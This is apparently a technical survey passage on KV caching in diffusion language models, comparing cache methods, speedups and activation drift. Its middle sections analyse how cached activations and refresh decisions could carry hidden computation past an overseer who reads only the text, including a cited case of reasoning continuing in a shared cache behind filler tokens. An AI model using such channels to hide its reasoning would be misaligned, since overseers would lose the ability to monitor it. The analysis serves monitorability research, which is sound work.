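| LLaDA Instruct | GPQA | 50 / 6 | 5.33 | 28.01 | 5.3× | 8.1× |
| LLaDA Instruct | Math | 50 / 1 | 23.65 | 31.02 | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| Dream Base | GPQA | 100 / 8 | 5.80 | 30.95 | 5.3× | 7.2× |
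| Dream Base | HumanEval | 5 / 1 | 21.43 | 27.40 | 1.3× | 1.4× |
| Dream Instruct | GSM8K | 25 / 2 | 6.39 | 24.52 | 3.8× | 4.6× |

The headline figure of 9.1 times is the reduction in arithmetic operations on questions about long documents. In tokens per second, the best speedup from the cache alone is 5.33 times. Some costs, such as starting each small computation on the GPU and moving data, do not shrink with the number of selected positions, so a much smaller $\rho$ would save little more time.

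With $K_r = 1$, the program recomputes the whole answer in every step and reuses only the prompt's entries. Five of the 32 combinations of model and task use this setting, with speed-ups of 1.3 to 2.7 times. Dream Instruct still reached a speed-up of 3.8 times on GSM8K while recomputing the whole answer every second step. Much of the gain therefore comes from reusing the prompt's entries, as with dKV-Cache.

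### Deciding when to refresh

Recomputing at a fixed interval can waste work when little has changed and miss a sudden change. *Attention Is All You Need for KV Cache in Diffusion LLMs* (Nguyen-Tri, Ranjan and Shen, 2025) proposes Elastic-Cache, which tests for change in every step. It fills in the answer through a sliding window over the leftmost remaining masks. In each step, the network recomputes the positions in the window, those just filled, and a few tokens used to test for change.

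To find these test tokens, the program adds up, in each layer, the attention that the window's positions pay to every token of the prompt and every committed token. The token with the highest total is the most-attended one for that layer. In the next step, the program checks how the test tokens distribute their own attention over the text. If $S^{t,l}$ stands for their attention weights in layer $l$ at step $t$, the measure is

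$$\sigma^{t,l} = \frac{S^{t-1,l}\cdot S^{t,l}}{\lVert S^{t-1,l}\rVert\,\lVert S^{t,l}\rVert}$$

If $\sigma^{t,l}$ falls below 0.9, the network recomputes the keys and values of all positions from layer $l+1$ to the last layer, within the same step. Nguyen-Tri and colleagues test the most-attended tokens because they found that these change least, so a clear change in them suggests that the others have changed at least as much.

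The signal comes from the attention weights of a single layer and affects only the layers above it. If the test fails in layer 20 of LLaDA's 32, the network recomputes layers 21 to 32 from stored copies of the vectors that enter layer 21, without repeating layers 1 to 20 for positions outside the window. Even if the test fails in the first layer, the stored vectors that enter the second layer do not change. After the first step, Elastic-Cache therefore never recomputes the whole text from its tokens, and a result in a lower layer can remain in use until the end of the answer.

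Cheong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EntropyCache*, take their signal from the end of the pass, when the program commits new tokens. They compute the entropy of the probabilities behind each committed token, a measure of how uncertain the choice was, and take the highest:

$$E^{t+1} = \max_{i \in D^{t+1}} \left(-\sum_j p_{ij}\log p_{ij}\right)$$

Here $D^{t+1}$ is the set of positions just filled, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$. If the result exceeds 1.5, the next step is a full pass over the text. Otherwise, the network recomputes only the masks in a window of 32 positions and up to 64 of the tokens committed since the last full pass. The idea is that a surprising token changes the other activations more than an expected one. The signal comes from the last layer's output and affects all layers in the next step.

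With natural logarithms, an entropy of 1.5 corresponds to an even choice among about 4.5 tokens. Cheong and colleagues also used Fast-dLLM's threshold rule in their tests, again at a confidence of 0.9. On LLaDA, a token that passes this threshold always has an entropy below 1.5, even if the remaining 10% of the probability is spread evenly over the other 126,463 tokens in the vocabulary. A full pass can therefore follow only a step in which no candidate reached 0.9 and the program had to commit its best guess. Dream's slightly larger vocabulary raises the limit slightly, but this should make no practical difference.

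While the model stays confident, nothing triggers a full pass, so a stored entry can remain in use for the rest of the answer. The generated text alone does not show when full passes happened, because it does not include the probabilities that triggered them.

### Deciding which positions to refresh

Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *d²Cache*, choose individual positions for each step and store keys and values for the rest. They found that those of a masked position change fastest in the few steps before the program fills it, so they try to predict which masks it will fill soon. LLaDA tends to continue close to the token it has just written. They therefore count the known tokens around each mask, giving nearby ones more weight:

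$$D(i) = \sum_{j \notin M} \exp\left(-\frac{|i-j|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $M$ is the set of masked positions and $\sigma$, a different quantity from the one in Elastic-Cache, is 10. A known token next to the mask counts almost fully, and one 20 positions away counts about 0.14. The program multiplies $D(i)$ by the model's confidence at position $i$ and recomputes the 32 masks with the highest products. By default it also uses this density of known tokens in choosing which token to commit, so the writing order moves roughly from left to right.

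To choose which prompt and committed tokens to recompute, Jiang and colleagues use attention rollout, which estimates how much each position contributes to every final vector. For each layer, the program averages the attention weights over all heads, adds the identity matrix to represent the part of each vector that the layer carries over unchanged, and scales every row to sum to one. It then multiplies the matrices of all the layers to get the estimate. Finally, it adds up each token's contributions and recomputes the smallest set of the most influential tokens whose combined share exceeds 10%.

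d²Cache thus combines confidence after the last layer with attention from every layer. Scores from one step determine which positions the network recomputes in the next. Jiang and colleagues describe no scheduled full refresh, so a position that never scores highly keeps its old keys and values to the end. Cheong and colleagues write that d²Cache also recomputes each newly committed token in the following step.

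A partial pass produces new predictions only for the positions it processes, so the program presumably uses confidence scores from earlier steps for the masked positions it skips. These scores would be a small second cache alongside the keys and values.

Jin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *TraceQuery*, question the aim of keeping stored vectors accurate. They argue that many errors don't affect the next token, while a few change the order in which the model fills the text and can lead it to a worse answer. They therefore run the model without a cache, record the order in which it fills the positions, and train a small separate network, called a router, to predict that order. Training the router doesn't change the language model, but each model needs its own router.

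The router scores every masked position $i$ from three numbers:

- the attention that recently filled positions pay to it in the last layer;
- the share of masks among its neighbours;
- its distance from the nearest recently filled position.

In training, the score $s_i$ determines the probability that the router gives to position $i$ as the next one in the recorded order:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j \in C}\exp(s_j)}$$

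where $C$ contains the masked positions still available. Training raises this probability for the position that the uncached model actually filled next, then removes that position from $C$ and repeats the procedure for the one after it.

When generating text, the program recomputes the five highest-scoring masked positions and the most recently committed position, and must then commit one of the five. The signal from the last layer therefore determines what the next step recomputes and limits which token the model can write there. For a 256-token answer with 16 full refreshes, Jin and colleagues estimate that the network processes about 8.45% as many answer positions as it would without a cache.

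They also tried giving the router the model's confidence values. Fresh values greatly improved its predictions of which positions came next. During cached generation, however, most values were several steps old, and every version that used them gave less accurate answers on average than the version without them. This suggests that the signal in d²Cache may also become less reliable as it gets older.

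### Comparing the speed of the methods

Each group reports favourable results for its own method. In tests by Liu and colleagues, dLLM-Cache made Dream 5.3 times as fast on GPQA, compared with 3.8 times for Fast-dLLM. Jiang and colleagues instead found Fast-dLLM faster than dLLM-Cache, with average speedups of 2.7 and 2.3 times over six tasks with LLaDA Instruct, and 3.5 times for d²Cache. Jin and colleagues tested the same model on batches of 16 texts and measured 2.1 times for TraceQuery, 1.2 for dLLM-Cache and 0.6 for d²Cache, which was slower than using no cache. They attribute the slowdown to batching, because the texts in a batch need different positions recomputed and the program recomputes every position that any of them needs.

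The largest speedups again include the effect of the threshold rule. Elastic-Cache reached 45.1 times on GSM8K, using the LLaDA-1.5 variant with 512 answer positions. The threshold rule alone accounts for a factor of 6.6, and the cache and its sliding window account for the remaining factor of 6.8. EntropyCache averaged 15.2 times on LLaDA over four standard benchmarks, where the threshold rule alone gave 4.2 times.

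Deciding what to refresh also takes time. On one GSM8K problem, Cheong and colleagues found that it took 14.5% of the total time for Elastic-Cache, 9.2% for d²Cache and 0.5% for EntropyCache. Elastic-Cache also needed about one gigabyte more memory than the other two because it stores queries and the vectors passed between layers.

### How long entries survive

The table gives the greatest age at which each method can still use a stored entry, assuming the program commits one token per step. An entry computed in step 1 and last used in step 4 has an age of 3 steps. The figures for dLLM-Cache use the longest intervals in the main tests, and those for TraceQuery assume evenly spaced refreshes.

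A cached entry may have been computed from older cached entries, so its age alone doesn't show how far back its dependence on earlier steps can reach. A full pass in dKV-Cache-Decode, Fast-dLLM or EntropyCache ends that dependence for the whole text. dLLM-Cache does this only when it refreshes the prompt and the answer in the same step, and FreeCache, Elastic-Cache and d²Cache never do it after the first step.

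| Method | What it stores | Greatest age of an entry | What triggers a refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| dKV-Cache-Decode | keys and values of the question and filled positions | 7 steps on LLaDA, 3 on Dream | every 8th or 4th step |
| dKV-Cache-Greedy | keys and values of all but a few positions | 1 step | every 2nd step |
| dKV-Cache-Prefill | keys and values of the prompt | rest of the answer | nothing |
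| dKV-Cache-PD | keys and values of the prompt and filled positions | prompt: rest of the answer; filled positions: until the next refresh | fixed interval, filled positions only |
| PrefixCache | keys and values to the left of the current block | 31 steps with blocks of 32 | end of a block |
| DualCache | keys and values outside the current block | 31 steps with blocks of 32 | end of a block |
| FreeCache | keys and values of the prompt and finished blocks | rest of the answer | nothing |
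| dLLM-Cache | keys, values, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs | prompt: 99 steps; answer: 7 steps | fixed intervals; between them, a change in value vectors, acting in the same layer and step |
| Elastic-Cache | keys, values, queries and the vectors between layers | rest of the answer | a change in the test tokens' attention in one layer, acting on the layers above in the same step |
| d²Cache | keys and values | rest of the answer | a position's confidence and known neighbours, or its attention over all layers, acting in the next step |
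| EntropyCache | keys and values | until the next full pass, possibly the rest of the answer | entropy above 1.5 at a newly filled position, acting on all layers in the next step |
| TraceQuery | keys and values | answer: 15 steps; prompt: longer | fixed schedule; between refreshes, the router's score, acting in the next step |

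## What a reused activation can carry: a derivation

Some stored vectors stay in use for hundreds of steps, but their age does not show how much unwritten computation they carry. Estimating that requires separate figures for the size of the store, the information it holds that the text lacks, and the length of the calculations that run through it. The store is very large. As long as committed tokens stay fixed, it holds little extra information, and in most methods it allows no calculation longer than a single pass through the network.

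Ma et al. and Wu et al. describe exactly what their caches store but do not ask these questions. Except where a source is named, the limits and proofs below are derived from their rules and are not published results.

### The size of the store

In LLaDA 8B, the keys and values at one position consist of 262,144 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take about 4.2 million bits, compared with about 17 bits for a token. For an answer of 256 positions, the keys and values take 134 megabytes, while the tokens would fit in 542 bytes.

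Much of this space is redundant. In the first layer, a position's key and value depend only on its token and its place in the text. They take up 131,072 bits, but anyone with the model can compute them from the token, so they contain at most the token's 17 bits. Vectors in higher layers combine content from many positions and can vary in many more ways. How much new information they give an overseer depends on what the overseer has saved.

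### What the store adds to a complete log

Let $x_s$ be the partly masked text, including the question, at the start of step $s$, and let $C_t$ be the store that the program uses in step $t$. The network's weights are fixed, and its calculations involve no chance. If the program picks tokens at random, the result appears in the next text. The store is therefore a function of the trajectory:

$$C_t = F(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_t), \qquad H(C_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t) = 0$$

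The conditional entropy $H(A \mid B)$ is the average number of bits that someone who knows $B$ still needs in order to know $A$. It is zero here, because someone with the model, the settings and the full trajectory can replay every step and get the same store. This also holds for methods that refresh according to the model's confidence, since the replay reproduces the confidence too.

In practice, a replay can differ in the last digits because GPUs may add numbers in a different order on each run. When d²Cache or TraceQuery processes a batch of texts, the store for one text also depends on the others, so the log has to include them all.

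Zero entropy means that a complete log determines the stored vectors, but an overseer still has to run the network to compute them. Similarly, the product of 4,817 and 3,926 adds no information to the two factors, but someone still has to calculate it. After computing the vectors, the overseer would still have to interpret them.

### What the store adds to the current text

An overseer may have only the text as it stands now. If $N(x_t)$ is the number of histories that could have led to this text, then

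$$H(C_t \mid x_t) \le \log_2 N(x_t)$$

because knowing the history would settle the store. Both Ma and colleagues and Wu and colleagues keep committed tokens fixed, so each earlier text is the current text with some of its tokens turned back into masks. The possible histories differ only in when the program committed each token.

With Fast-dLLM, even this makes no difference to the store. Anyone with the current text can rebuild it as follows:

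1. Find the current block, which is the leftmost one that still contains masks.
2. Replace all the tokens in this block with masks.
3. Run the network once on the result and keep the keys and values outside the block.

In the traced example with two blocks of three positions, the text at the start of the last step is "48 + 24 = □ km". Masking the second block gives "48 + 24 □ □ □", the text from which the program computed its store in step 4. The order in which it filled "=" and "km" has no effect on the stored vectors. Both PrefixCache and DualCache therefore carry zero bits of information beyond the current text, even though DualCache's entries for masked positions may contain tentative predictions.

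FreeCache, the caching rule in FlashDLM, never refreshes its entries. If it stores each block only after the block is full, the entries still carry no information beyond the text, because a person can recompute them by replaying the answer one finished block at a time, with all later positions masked.

dKV-Cache-Decode is different because it adds entries one at a time while the text is changing. Suppose it generates the same answer and refreshes every eight steps, as in Ma and colleagues' tests on LLaDA. After four steps, the text reads "48 + 24 = □ □". The program could have committed these four tokens in $4! = 24$ orders. The table shows, for three of them, the text from which the network computed two of the stored entries.

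| Order of commitment | Text behind the entry for "48" | Text behind the entry for "24" |
|---|---|---|
| "+", "48", "24", "=" | 48 + □ □ □ □ | 48 + 24 □ □ □ |
| "24", "=", "48", "+" | 48 □ 24 = □ □ | □ □ 24 □ □ □ |
| "48", "24", "=", "+" | 48 □ □ □ □ □ | 48 □ 24 □ □ □ |

The stored vectors for "48" can contain content from "24" only in the second order. In the other two, position 3 still held a mask when the network computed those vectors. Identifying one of 24 equally likely orders takes $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits, which is about a quarter of a token. The store can add at most this much information to what the text already contains at that point.

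A full refresh computes every activation from the same text, so only commitments made after it can add information. An overseer has to work out which tokens were committed since the refresh and in what order. If the program fills one position per step and has filled $m$ positions, $k$ of them since the refresh, there are $m!/(m-k)!$ possible histories.

On GSM8K, Ma and colleagues ran LLaDA with 256 answer positions in blocks of 32. The number of histories is largest just before the end of a block, when 31 of its positions are full, seven of them filled since the refresh. The next table compares this case with others.

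| Case | Possible histories | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Four tokens, one per step | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| Four tokens, any number per step | 75 | 6.2 bits |
| dKV-Cache-Decode on GSM8K, one token per step | about 13 billion | 34 bits |
| Fast-dLLM on LLaDA-V, 96 positions, refresh every 32 steps, one token per step | about $10^{25}$ | 83 bits |
| 256 tokens in any order, one per step, no full refresh after the first step | $256!$ | 1,684 bits |

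LLaDA-V appears here because Fast-dLLM refreshes its stored activations at fixed intervals within a long block, so masking the whole block no longer recovers the text as it stood at the last refresh. Just before the end of the block, an overseer would have to know which 31 of its 95 tokens came after that refresh, though not their order. The last row applies to methods such as d²Cache that may never recompute the whole text, and its limit is equal to about 99 tokens.

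The real figures are probably lower, because models do not fill positions in a random order. If the program always takes the most likely token at the most confident position, the question and the settings determine the whole history.

Even a few bits of information about the order in which the program committed tokens could matter to an overseer. In a finished answer reading "48 + 24 = 72 km", the sum seems to lead to the total. If the program committed "72" first, the network had settled on the total before the working was in the text. An overseer can see this order in a log of the trajectory but not in the finished text.

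### When the program erases tokens

These limits depend on committed tokens staying in place. Methods such as MDPO can remask a committed token, after which the current text no longer contains everything used to compute the stored activations.

Suppose the text reads "48 + 24 = □ □", and dKV-Cache-Decode commits the wrong total "68" in step 5 and "km" in step 6. In step 7, the network computes the entry for "km" that the program will keep. Because "68" is still in the text, the entry contains some information from "68" from the second layer upwards. The program then erases "68", so step 8 starts with the text "48 + 24 = □ km".

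Without a cache, the network would predict position 5 from this text alone. With the cache, position 5 attends to the stored vectors of "km" and can pick up traces of "68". These traces might make the network less or more likely to repeat the mistake.

The one-step delay causes another problem. dKV-Cache-Decode uses the previous step's masks to decide which positions to recompute, and position 5 was not masked then. Applied literally, the rule would reuse the stored vectors of "68" for one more step and produce no new prediction for position 5. A program that erases tokens would therefore have to discard their stored entries, but their traces in the neighbours' entries would remain until the next refresh.

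An erased token can add up to 17 bits, plus the information in its position and in the steps at which the program wrote and erased it. A program could erase and rewrite the same position many times, so the length of the answer no longer limits the total. The only limits left are the size of the store and the number of steps since the last full refresh.

Fast-dLLM is less exposed to this. If the program erases tokens only in the current block, the store contains no trace of them, because the network computed the stored activations when the whole block was masked. But if the program erased a token in a finished block, that token's entry and its traces in other tokens' entries would stay in use until the current block was full.

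Ma et al. and Wu et al. did not design their caches for models that erase tokens, so we don't know whether a network would use such traces. A complete log would still contain "68" and determine the stored activations. With remasking, an overseer needs that log because the current text may be missing a token that influenced the next prediction.

### Measuring the length of a hidden calculation

Besides what information a reused activation can carry, an overseer wants to know how long a calculation can continue without passing through the text, because planning and other difficult tasks seem to need many sequential steps. Opaque serial depth measures this length.

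Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined it in March 2026 by treating the network as a circuit of simple operations called gates. A gate applies a function to one number or combines two, for example by adding or multiplying them. The circuit's depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. Adding $n$ numbers takes a depth of about $\log_2 n$, because the gates can add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. In their worked example, a small network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four units has a depth of at most 9.

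Someone then has to decide which values in the circuit a person can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests: whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the value, and whether training shaped the value to resemble human text. If $f^u$ is the function that computes a readable value $u$ from earlier readable values, then

$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_u \; \operatorname{Depth}(f^u)$$

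where $\operatorname{Depth}$ is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the function. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit in general, so in practice the figures are upper bounds. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound is 11,662 at the maximum text length.

Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, first published a version of their own in September 2026. They call it NLS depth, and it has stricter rules for what counts as readable:

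- The model must have started from pre-training that taught it to produce human-understandable output at that point.
- The output must not include new symbols or vectors without such a meaning.
- Nobody may have modified the model to treat its tokens as a different kind of data.
- Training must not send gradients back through the output from later parts of the computation.

Sheffield and colleagues use looser rules for gates. A gate may compute any function of two 32-bit values, as long as the whole circuit has at most $10^{26}$ gates. This makes their bounds smaller. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, they arrived at 1,954, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a bound of 4,490 by hand.

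Sheffield and colleagues also give an approximate formula for a standard Transformer:

$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the length of a vector, and $S$ is the length of the text. For LLaDA 8B and a text of 512 tokens, the formula gives $32 \times (48 + 9 + 17) = 2{,}368$.

### How the definitions treat stored activations

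Both groups discuss diffusion models and stored activations, but neither analyzes an approximate cache. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assign a text diffusion model the depth of one pass, however many steps it takes. They reason that the network computes each step's tokens from the previous step's tokens. An approximate cache breaks this assumption because some of the network's input is then stored activations rather than tokens.

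They also consider "persistent black box memory", where a model reads stored activations, processes them further and writes the results back. Each round can add to the calculation behind a stored item, so model size and text length no longer limit the calculation's depth. The number of runs or writes would still limit it, but they expect this limit to be too high to offer any assurance.

Sheffield and colleagues similarly conclude that, for what they call opaque memory banks, the longest chain of opaque memories determines the depth. They also assign high depth to diffusion models that pass vectors alongside the tokens.

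They discuss ordinary caching when considering an alternative definition, under which any output of only a few bits would count as readable. A model could evade this definition by computing thousands of bits in one pass, caching them, and releasing a few in each later pass. One remedy they consider is to cap the number of bits passed on at a fixed fraction of the operations performed, which would rule out passes that do almost no computing of their own.

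In most cases, the way an approximate cache works keeps it from being an opaque memory in the full sense. If it were one, an answer generated in 256 steps could have a depth of $256 \times 2{,}368$, or about 606,000.

### Why reuse at the same layer adds no depth

In all the caching methods described so far, the network reuses a stored vector only at the layer that computed it. For example, keys and values from layer 20 go back into layer 20, never into layer 3. This is enough to prove that reuse cannot lengthen a chain beyond one pass through the layers.

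Let $h_i^{l}(t)$ be the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ in step $t$, and let $h_i^{0}(t)$ be the vector that stands for the token or mask at that position. We claim that, for every step $t$, any path from a visible token or mask to $h_i^{l}(t)$ passes through at most $l$ layers.

For $l = 0$, the claim holds because the vector comes directly from the text. Suppose it holds for layer $l-1$ at all positions and steps. In step $t$, layer $l$ receives $h_i^{l-1}(t)$ and the keys and values of the other positions. A fresh key or value comes from $h_j^{l-1}(t)$, and a stored one comes from $h_j^{l-1}(s)$ for some earlier step $s$. Both have passed through at most $l-1$ layers, and layer $l$ adds one more. The claim therefore holds for layer $l$, and by induction for all 32 layers of LLaDA.

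The same argument applies to dLLM-Cache. A stored attention or feed-forward output of layer $l$ is the result of at most $l$ layers of computation, and the program adds it to the vector passing through that same layer. In a partial update, dLLM-Cache also selects the positions whose value vectors changed most. This selection adds some gates to each layer but affects only that layer and those above it.

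A chain can begin with a token in step 1 and end with a token in step 256, but along the way it can only stay at the same layer or move up. The circuit for the whole answer gets wider but not deeper. For a text of 512 tokens, 256 full passes take about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations, far below Sheffield and colleagues' limit of $10^{26}$ gates.

The cache does not let the network resume a computation where the previous step stopped. Suppose working out the total 72 takes 40 layers and the network has 32. After step 1, the top layer's cached keys and values would hold the result of 31 layers of work, but in step 2 the network could read them only at the top layer, where no layers remain to continue the computation. It would have to write down an intermediate result, such as "48", and start again from there.

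The proof fails if a cache connects different depths. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes such a case in Huginn, a left-to-right model that runs the same layers several times for each token. These repeated runs share a limited number of cache slots to save memory.

With ten rounds and five slots, the sixth round overwrites the first round's slot. The next token's first round can then read what the sixth round stored for the previous token. Each token can therefore add about five rounds to the chain, so 100 tokens could add about 500, although no single token gets more than ten. MBaert points out that the written tokens could be arbitrary filler while the reasoning continues in the cache. Sheffield and colleagues agree that this kind of sharing would make depth grow in proportion to the number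 of tokens.

### Refresh decisions as a way around the proof

The proof covers the stored vectors but not the decisions about which of them to refresh. In EntropyCache, d²Cache and TraceQuery, these decisions depend on results from the last layer and change what the network computes in the next step, from near the bottom layer upward. Information can therefore travel from the top of the network to lower layers without appearing in the text. Similarly, in Elastic-Cache, attention in any layer can determine which tokens the network recomputes as test tokens in the next step.

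In EntropyCache, the link carries one bit per step, indicating whether the next step is a full pass. A sequence of 256 such steps forms a chain of about 606,000 levels. A much shallower circuit can compute the same result, and the definitions use the shallowest one.

A full pass removes the effect of all earlier refresh decisions. For a given trajectory, the store at any step therefore depends only on when the last full pass took place, and in an answer of 256 steps there are at most 256 possible times. A circuit can compute the store for every possible time in parallel, along with the refresh decision that would follow. It can then compute the actual sequence of decisions by combining neighbouring steps in pairs, then combining those pairs, and so on for eight rounds.

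The circuit needs at most 32,896 passes in parallel, or about $2.5 \times 10^{17}$ operations for a 512-token text. It is perhaps one or two hundred levels deeper than a single pass. Sheffield and colleagues reason the same way about Mamba, a model that normally updates a hidden state token by token. They assign it only a moderate increase in depth because a parallel calculation gives the same result.

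The other two methods can pass on more information. d²Cache chooses 32 masks to recompute, and a choice of 32 positions out of 256 can carry up to 135 bits, or about eight tokens. There are far too many combinations for a circuit of the permitted size to try them all, so the best available bound is one pass per step, or about 606,000 levels. TraceQuery chooses five masks, and that choice can carry up to 33 bits. Its full refreshes should interrupt the chain, so the bound falls to 16 passes, or about 38,000 levels, for a 256-token answer with 16 refreshes.

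The danger is probably smaller than these figures imply. For the link to support a long calculation, the network would have to encode an intermediate result in its confidence or attention, then detect in the next step which positions the program had refreshed. It could not detect this from the first layer's keys and values, which are the same whether fresh or stored. LLaDA and Dream were also trained without a cache, so their training never rewarded encoding results this way.

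Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that depth can be misleading when a link does very little. Their example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a left-to-right model that repeatedly rescales small groups of 16 numbers. This rescaling accounts for 12,200 levels of the model's depth, but they consider it incapable of any dangerous reasoning. This reason for discounting depth is weaker for refresh decisions because, although the link itself is narrow, a full network with billions of learned weights operates between one decision and the next.

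An overseer can easily record these decisions. The log would need one extra bit per step for EntropyCache and a list of positions for the other methods. It would show exactly what had passed between steps other than through the text and the stored vectors.

### What reuse adds and what it removes

A cache lets the network combine vectors computed from several texts, whereas without one, all the vectors in a pass come from the same text. In DualCache, for example, a position in the current block can attend both to the block's new tokens and to a tentative prediction that the network made before it filled in any of them. A pass over a single text would not produce this combination, even though the depth is the same.

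More computation can therefore contribute to each token. Sheffield and colleagues propose a second measure, mainly for groups of communicating models: the total number of operations in a system connected by opaque states. For one token in the first block, with 256 positions each for the question and the answer, this total is 7.7 trillion without a cache, based on operation counts from Wu and colleagues. With DualCache, it is 8.2 trillion, because one full pass and one partial pass contribute. In dKV-Cache-Decode on LLaDA, up to one full pass and seven partial passes can contribute, because each partial pass may add entries that later ones use.

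Reuse also loses information, because stored activations do not reflect tokens committed after they were computed. Suppose the text already contains "bank" and the program then commits "river" next to it. In a fresh pass, the position of "bank" attends to "river", and its vectors in the higher layers come to represent a riverbank, a meaning that other positions can then use. If the stored keys and values of "bank" are reused instead, they still reflect the text without "river", and every position that uses the word has to combine the two tokens itself.

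The loss affects the question as well. When LLaDA commits "48" without a cache, the positions describing Lily's first four hours can attend to it, and later layers can get from those positions the information that this part of the problem is done. When the question's entries are reused from the cache, new tokens can influence one another only through the positions that the network still recomputes, which in DualCache are the 32 positions of the current block. Until the next refresh, results computed from earlier versions of the text remain available throughout the network, but the newest tokens have fewer routes to affect the answer.

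## How far stored activations drift from fresh ones

A stored key or value comes from an earlier text, but this matters little if a fresh computation would give nearly the same vector. A stored vector $c$ is the sum of the fresh vector $f$ and the drift $\delta$:

$$c = f + \delta$$

The network can compute $f$ from the current text at any time, so $\delta$ is the only part of a stored vector that recomputing would not reproduce. If $\delta$ is zero, the stored vector matches the fresh one exactly, and if $\delta$ is small, reuse preserves little information that recomputing would lose.

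The cache designers measured how much activations change between steps, mostly by comparing fresh vectors from consecutive steps. This gives the drift of an entry that is one step old. The drift of an older entry can be larger, because the activations have changed several times since it was stored and because, in a running cache, some of the new vectors also depend on stored ones.

### The change when a token replaces a mask

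Ma and colleagues ran LLaDA with 128 positions, 128 steps and blocks of 64, and measured the Euclidean distance between each position's key and value vectors in consecutive steps. The vectors stayed similar overall. They changed most at the step where a position received its token, and next most in the early steps of the answer. One likely reason for the early changes is that each new token adds a lot when little text is in place. Once a position had its token, its keys and values settled, while those of masked positions kept fluctuating.

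Cheong and colleagues measured the same pattern on a larger scale. They ran LLaDA 8B Instruct on 64 problems from each of four tests, including MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems. Their measure is cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity), which is 0 for vectors that point in the same direction and 1 for vectors at right angles. The table shows the average change in value vectors from one step to the next, by the number of steps since the program committed the token.

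| Test | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.617 | 0.083 | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| MATH500 | 0.644 | 0.129 | 0.074 | 0.047 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| MBPP | 0.659 | 0.137 | 0.080 | 0.052 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| HumanEval | 0.644 | 0.121 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.012 |

The one-step column compares the last pass in which the position held a mask with the first pass in which it held the token. The next change is a fifth to a seventh as large. After five steps, the change per step is roughly three to four times what it is after 40.

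Cheong and colleagues take this as a reason to keep recomputing a token for several steps after it appears, whereas dKV-Cache does so for only one. The two findings are compatible because dKV-Cache's one-step delay prevents it from storing a mask's vectors as a token's. This avoids the change of about 0.6, by far the largest, but all the smaller changes that follow become drift.

The smaller changes can add up. If each goes in an unrelated direction, the cosine similarities multiply. On GSM8K, the changes after two and three steps would leave a similarity of 0.917 × 0.956, or about 0.88, between the stored vector and a fresh one. dKV-Cache-Decode can use an entry on LLaDA until it is seven steps old. Interpolating the missing columns gives a similarity of about 0.76 at that age. The actual similarity would be higher if later changes partly reversed earlier ones, and lower if they all went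 the same way.

Drift also varies between tokens, which averages don't show. Cheong and colleagues tracked the last-layer value vectors of two initially masked positions as one GSM8K answer was generated over 256 denoising steps. One vector changed sharply when its position received a token and soon settled, while the other kept changing for many steps.

### Prompts and distant masks

Wu and colleagues compared steps further apart by calculating the cosine similarity of keys and values between every pair of steps in a LLaDA Instruct run of more than 120 steps. In the prompt, the similarity was close to 1 between steps within the same block and fell as the steps grew further apart. The colour scale of their chart goes down only to 0.84 for the prompt and 0.88 for the last block of the answer, although they label the similarity between distant steps "very low".

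Cheong and colleagues found that when a token replaces a mask, the similarity between the old and new value vectors is only 0.34 to 0.38. By comparison, a similarity of 0.84 means the prompt's vectors change little even over a whole answer. The comparison is rough, because Wu and colleagues combine keys with values and give one number for a whole block, which can hide large changes at a few positions. For example, if 5 of 100 positions dropped to a similarity of 0.5 and the rest stayed at 1, the average would still be 0.975.

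Liu and colleagues compared activations at each position between adjacent denoising steps. Keys, values, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs barely changed at prompt positions, and changed much at only a small share of answer positions. Among the 25% of answer positions whose keys or values changed most, the size of that change correlated strongly with the change in the attention and feed-forward outputs.

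However, the correlation covers only the positions that changed most, the ones dLLM-Cache would recompute at its usual setting. It is not evidence that outputs are stable at the other 75% of positions, where dLLM-Cache reuses them. In the first layer, for example, a masked position's value vector stays the same when a neighbour receives a token, but its attention output changes. Comparing value vectors can therefore miss drift in cached features.

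Results on how much activations change at masked positions seem to conflict. Ma and colleagues found that they fluctuate, but Wu and colleagues found that those in the last block barely change between adjacent steps, which DualCache relies on. Distance probably explains most of the difference. Nguyen-Tri and colleagues found that nearby masks attend strongly to one another, while distant ones have little influence. Jiang and colleagues found that a masked position's keys and values change fastest shortly before the model fills it. The last block is far from the text being written until late in the answer, so its activations change little for most of the process.

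DualCache therefore stores activations for most masked positions while they are fairly stable. The masks just to the right of the current block are probably the exception, because they are close to the new tokens and soon to be filled. Tentative predictions there are also the most likely to be both well developed and out of date.

### Drift in deeper layers

Nguyen-Tri and colleagues define drift at position $i$, step $t$ and layer $\ell$ as the distance that the key and the value have moved since the previous step:

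$$\Delta_i^{t,\ell} = \lVert K_i^{t,\ell} - K_i^{t-1,\ell}\rVert_2 + \lVert V_i^{t,\ell} - V_i^{t-1,\ell}\rVert_2$$

Drift among committed tokens grows with depth. It is zero in the first layer because keys and values there don't depend on other tokens. The deeper layers, which drift the most, are also the most likely to preserve an intermediate result.

Nguyen-Tri and colleagues also offer a proof that drift grows with depth, but it adds little to the measurements. They assume that the vectors passed between layers stop changing in the shallow layers and keep changing in the deep ones. They then extend this to keys and values by treating an upper limit on key and value drift as a lower limit.

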